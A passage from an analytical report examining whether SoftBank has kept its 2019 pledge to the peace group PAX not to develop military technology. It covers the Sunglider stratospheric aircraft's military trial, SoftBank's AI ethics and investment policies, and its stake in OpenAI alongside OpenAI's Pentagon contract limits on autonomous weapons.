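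Entering the army's tests would not in itself have broken the pledge. The army tested the robots in a small-unit combat scenario, but the tasks included guarding checkpoints, clearing obstacles and fighting fires, which a robot can do unarmed. Boston Dynamics' rules allow it to sell robots for such work.

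## SoftBank's own record on military work since the sale

SoftBank told PAX that it had no intention to develop technology with possible military uses. This statement was about SoftBank itself, so it still applied after the company sold Boston Dynamics. Since the sale, SoftBank has published policies on AI, human rights and investment, helped develop an aircraft that the US Department of Defense has tested, and invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI.

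### The policies SoftBank has published

SoftBank Corp., the telecoms company named in the 2019 answer, adopted its *SoftBank AI Ethics Policy* in July 2022 and revised it in July 2026. The policy does not mention weapons or armed forces, but two passages are relevant to both. The company believes that AI "should be used only as a decision-making aid for people", and it commits to striving for AI that does not threaten anyone's life, liberty, dignity or property.

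Taken literally, the first passage rules out a lethal autonomous weapon, because such a weapon makes the decision instead of aiding it. That is close to PAX's requirement of meaningful human control. But SoftBank Corp. states a belief and an aim, not a prohibition, and does not define "appropriately involved". The first passage would permit software that recommends targets to an officer. The second might exclude that software, but only as an aim.

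SoftBank Corp.'s *SoftBank Human Rights Policy* does not mention weapons or military use either. It cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights among its standards. The company commits to avoiding involvement in human rights violations through any of its products or services, and requires the same of suppliers and business partners. The policy could therefore apply in an extreme case, such as a weapon that killed people unlawfully, but its section on AI is about discrimination.

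SoftBank Corp. now has more of the procedure that PAX recommended in 2019. According to SoftBank Group's *Responsible AI*, the telecoms company set up an AI ethics committee with outside experts in April 2024, and since December 2024 it has vetted riskier AI projects more strictly. It also trains its staff in AI ethics every year. Its AI ethics policy applied to 88 of its group companies in October 2025. But its published policies give the people who run this procedure no rule on weapons.

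SoftBank Group's *Portfolio Companies' Sustainability* summarises the investment policy of the parent company, SoftBank Group Corp. The group assesses four topics before it invests: responsible AI, climate change, human rights and governance. Under human rights, the summary lists forced labour, discrimination and harassment. At the group's Vision Funds, according to SoftBank Group (2025), staff score a company on each topic, flag risks in the memo to the investment committee, and stay in dialogue with the company after investing. The policy summary doesn't name any kind of business that the group refuses to invest in. An assessor could raise autonomous weapons under "responsible AI", but nothing in the summary requires it.

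The slogan about the "Information Revolution", which opens the AI ethics policy, is the only part of the 2019 answer that these documents repeat. SoftBank is not known to have publicly narrowed or withdrawn the answer since. Unlike Google, it had no published rule to delete, so it could let the answer lapse without an announcement.

### An aircraft for the stratosphere

The best evidence on what SoftBank develops itself is Sunglider, a solar-powered uncrewed aircraft with a 78-metre wingspan. SoftBank Corp. wants to use such aircraft as flying mobile phone masts, known in the industry as high-altitude platform stations (HAPS). It began the programme in 2017, two years before it answered PAX. Its development partner is AeroVironment, an American defence company that also makes loitering munitions, drones that circle until they dive onto a target. AeroVironment (2020) said that HAPSMobile,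 a joint venture majority-owned by SoftBank Corp., was paying for Sunglider's development and testing.

In August 2024 AeroVironment and the US Department of Defense flew an improved Sunglider in New Mexico. SoftBank Corp. (2024) announced that the aircraft had reached the stratosphere with several payloads "to support the DoD's requirements", and that the company would use the trial data to develop it further. The company mentioned the department's requirements again on its news site two weeks later (SoftBank Corp., 2024).

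AeroVironment was more explicit about those requirements. Its *AV Successfully Flight Tests New Solar-Powered Aircraft, Redefines Stratospheric Payload Capabilities* (2024), published a day before SoftBank's announcement, called the upgraded aircraft Horus A, "the new version of Sunglider for government applications". The aircraft had carried a tactical radio and a radar that produces images of the ground. AeroVironment listed long-endurance surveillance and reconnaissance among the aircraft's future tasks, and added that many of its capabilities could help battlefield swarms of smaller drones "like Switchblade 600", one of AeroVironment's loitering munitions. The company said the improvements made for Horus A "flow back" into its work on Sunglider with SoftBank.

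The Sunglider trial is harder to reconcile with the 2019 answer than the French army's trial of Spot. Sunglider is SoftBank Corp.'s own project, so the answer covers it whether the company was speaking for itself or for the whole group. SoftBank Corp. also knew of the military trial, publicised it as a success and planned to benefit from the data. By 2024 it was developing technology that "could be used for military purposes".

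SoftBank can reply that its own purpose was civilian. It describes the programme as a way to connect remote areas and restore communications after disasters, and AeroVironment turned the aircraft into a military version. On the narrower reading of the answer, which depends on the developer's purpose, this is a fair defence of how the project began, but a weaker one of continuing after the trial, when SoftBank knew that work on each version was helping the other. Neither company said in its announcement whether SoftBank could have refused to let AeroVironment make a military version.

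Neither announcement suggests that SoftBank has broken its commitment on lethal autonomous weapons. Sunglider carries radios and sensors and does not attack targets. A Horus A that relayed signals to Switchblade munitions could form part of an autonomous weapon system only if the munitions met PAX's definition, and AeroVironment does not describe such a system. Nor does either announcement suggest that SoftBank worked on the munitions. But if PAX repeated its survey, it would have to consider whether Sunglider was a "relevant military project" under its second criterion.

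SoftBank's more recent work on these aircraft looks civilian. TelecomTV's *SoftBank boasts HAPS trial success, eyes launch in 2027* describes a trial in Japan in which SoftBank and another partner, Sceye, provided communications to smartphones and drones. SoftBank Corp. is also researching batteries and solar cells for high-altitude aircraft with support from NEDO, a Japanese state research funder. According to pv magazine's *SoftBank Corp.’s Research on High Energy Density Battery Packs*, the four-year project belongs to an initiative on "maritime domain awareness", which means keeping track of what happens at sea. Coastguards, rescue services and navies all need to do this and would all benefit from a better battery, so the funding does not show that SoftBank is building anything for a navy.

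### Military customers in Japan

Japan's armed forces are interested in the same kind of aircraft. In May 2026 the defence ministry announced a study, costing about 239 million yen, of what it would take to operate Japanese-made HAPS. It expects the aircraft to provide faster and more reliable communications on remote islands and to help units deploy. The ministry gave the contract to Space Compass, not SoftBank.

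Searches found no contract between SoftBank and the ministry. This does not rule out Japanese defence work by SoftBank, since a subcontract or classified project might leave no public trace. The ministry's plans confirm that an aircraft serving as a phone mast is useful to an army even without a radar or weapon on board.

SoftBank Corp. has at least one military customer in Japan, the US Air Force. Govly's *Delivery Order #FA520926F9091* (2026) records a $6,878.73 order for telecoms service in March 2026, under a standing agreement with the company. Selling ordinary phone service to an air force does not conflict with any sensible reading of SoftBank's 2019 answer.

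### What SoftBank controls

Sunglider is also part of the record of companies that SoftBank controls. SoftBank Corp. controlled HAPSMobile when the joint venture was paying for the aircraft, and SoftBank Group Corp. controls SoftBank Corp. SoftBank Group Corp. could therefore have limited military work across the whole programme, but no such limit is public.

The group's existing rules would not have provided one. Its investment policy applies to SoftBank Group Corp. and its investment subsidiaries but excludes listed subsidiaries such as SoftBank Corp. The parent does oversee AI across the group. It set up an AI working group in April 2024 and assesses its group companies every year. It describes its approach as respecting their "diversity and autonomy", which suggests that it leaves decisions about particular customers to them.

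A group-wide rule would be relevant to several SoftBank companies. SoftBank Group's examples of companies in its portfolio or group include Brain, whose software runs about 47,000 mobile robots; Zipline, which delivers medicine and food by drone; and Stack AV, which develops self-driving lorries. SoftBank presents all three as civilian businesses, but they work in or near fields that PAX picked out in 2019, ground robots and autonomous aircraft, where a new customer can put a civilian product to military use.

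### The stake in OpenAI

OpenAI is a company that SoftBank partly owns but does not control. On 27 February 2026 SoftBank Group Corp. agreed to invest a further $30 billion through its second Vision Fund, as SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out. It paid in three equal parts on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), reporting SoftBank's November results, puts the resulting stake at about 13%. SoftBank valued it at $99.6 billion, according to Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*

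Late on the same day in February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reported that he said the department had accepted OpenAI's safety limits. Over the previous days, the Pentagon had attacked Anthropic, a rival AI company, over similar limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The shared date may well be a coincidence. SoftBank had already contracted to pay when the agreement became public, but it made all three payments afterwards.

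OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the US government's newer name for the Defense Department, describes a deal that puts the company's AI systems into classified environments. OpenAI says it does not allow the systems to be used for mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract otherwise permits "all lawful purposes".

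The contract clause on weapons is narrower than the principle. It forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires it, the clause does not forbid the use. The clause also cites a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing before AI is used in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, which implies that the department has not ruled out such systems altogether. OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the government cannot loosen the limit by changing them. In the published clause, however, only the directive carries a date.

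OpenAI also relies on technical limits. The Pentagon can access the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", meaning computers on board the equipment. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It also runs its own safety filters, keeps security-cleared staff involved and can end the contract if the government breaks it.

The cloud limit is an obstacle to using OpenAI's models in a drone that must keep fighting after it loses its radio link. It is less of an obstacle for a connected weapon that receives its targets from a distant computer. PAX's definition could also cover that weapon, because the definition does not depend on where the computer is. To prevent such use, OpenAI relies on its filters, its staff and the contract. OpenAI says these safeguards make it "confident" that its models cannot power autonomous weapons,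 and there is no evidence that the models have done so.

### Whether investing counts as developing

SoftBank's wording favours it here, because it told PAX what it would not develop, and a shareholder with 13% does not develop a company's products or choose its customers. PAX's separate grade for Alibaba supports this reading. If every minority shareholder were responsible for a company's military contracts, any pension fund with shares in Microsoft would be responsible for Microsoft's. And if only the telecoms company answered PAX, its answer did not cover what its parent buys.

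But PAX credited SoftBank as "Boston Dynamics owner", and SoftBank's engineers had not designed Spot either. If "develop" covers only what a company's own staff build, the promise meant very little from a self-described "strategic investment holding company", whose main business is choosing what to own. SoftBank also paid the $30 billion in a fundraising round, so the money went to OpenAI itself rather than to another investor selling shares. Singh adds that SoftBank has committed billions more to data centres that OpenAI is expected to use. That commitment makes SoftBank more than a passive shareholder, but it does not connect SoftBank to the Pentagon's work, because OpenAI does not say whose data centres run its classified systems.

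The comparison with Boston Dynamics is limited because SoftBank cannot order OpenAI to refuse Pentagon work. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI therefore does not break the 2019 promise. As OpenAI describes it, the contract also does not permit the weapons PAX asked about.

SoftBank's own investment policy still treats the conduct of companies it invests in, including OpenAI, as its concern. The group assesses how a company handles AI and human rights before investing, and presses for improvements afterwards. It could ask about autonomous weapons in the same way without controlling the company. SoftBank Group says it updates the list of topics it considers as circumstances change, but neither its 2025 report nor its current summary lists weapons.
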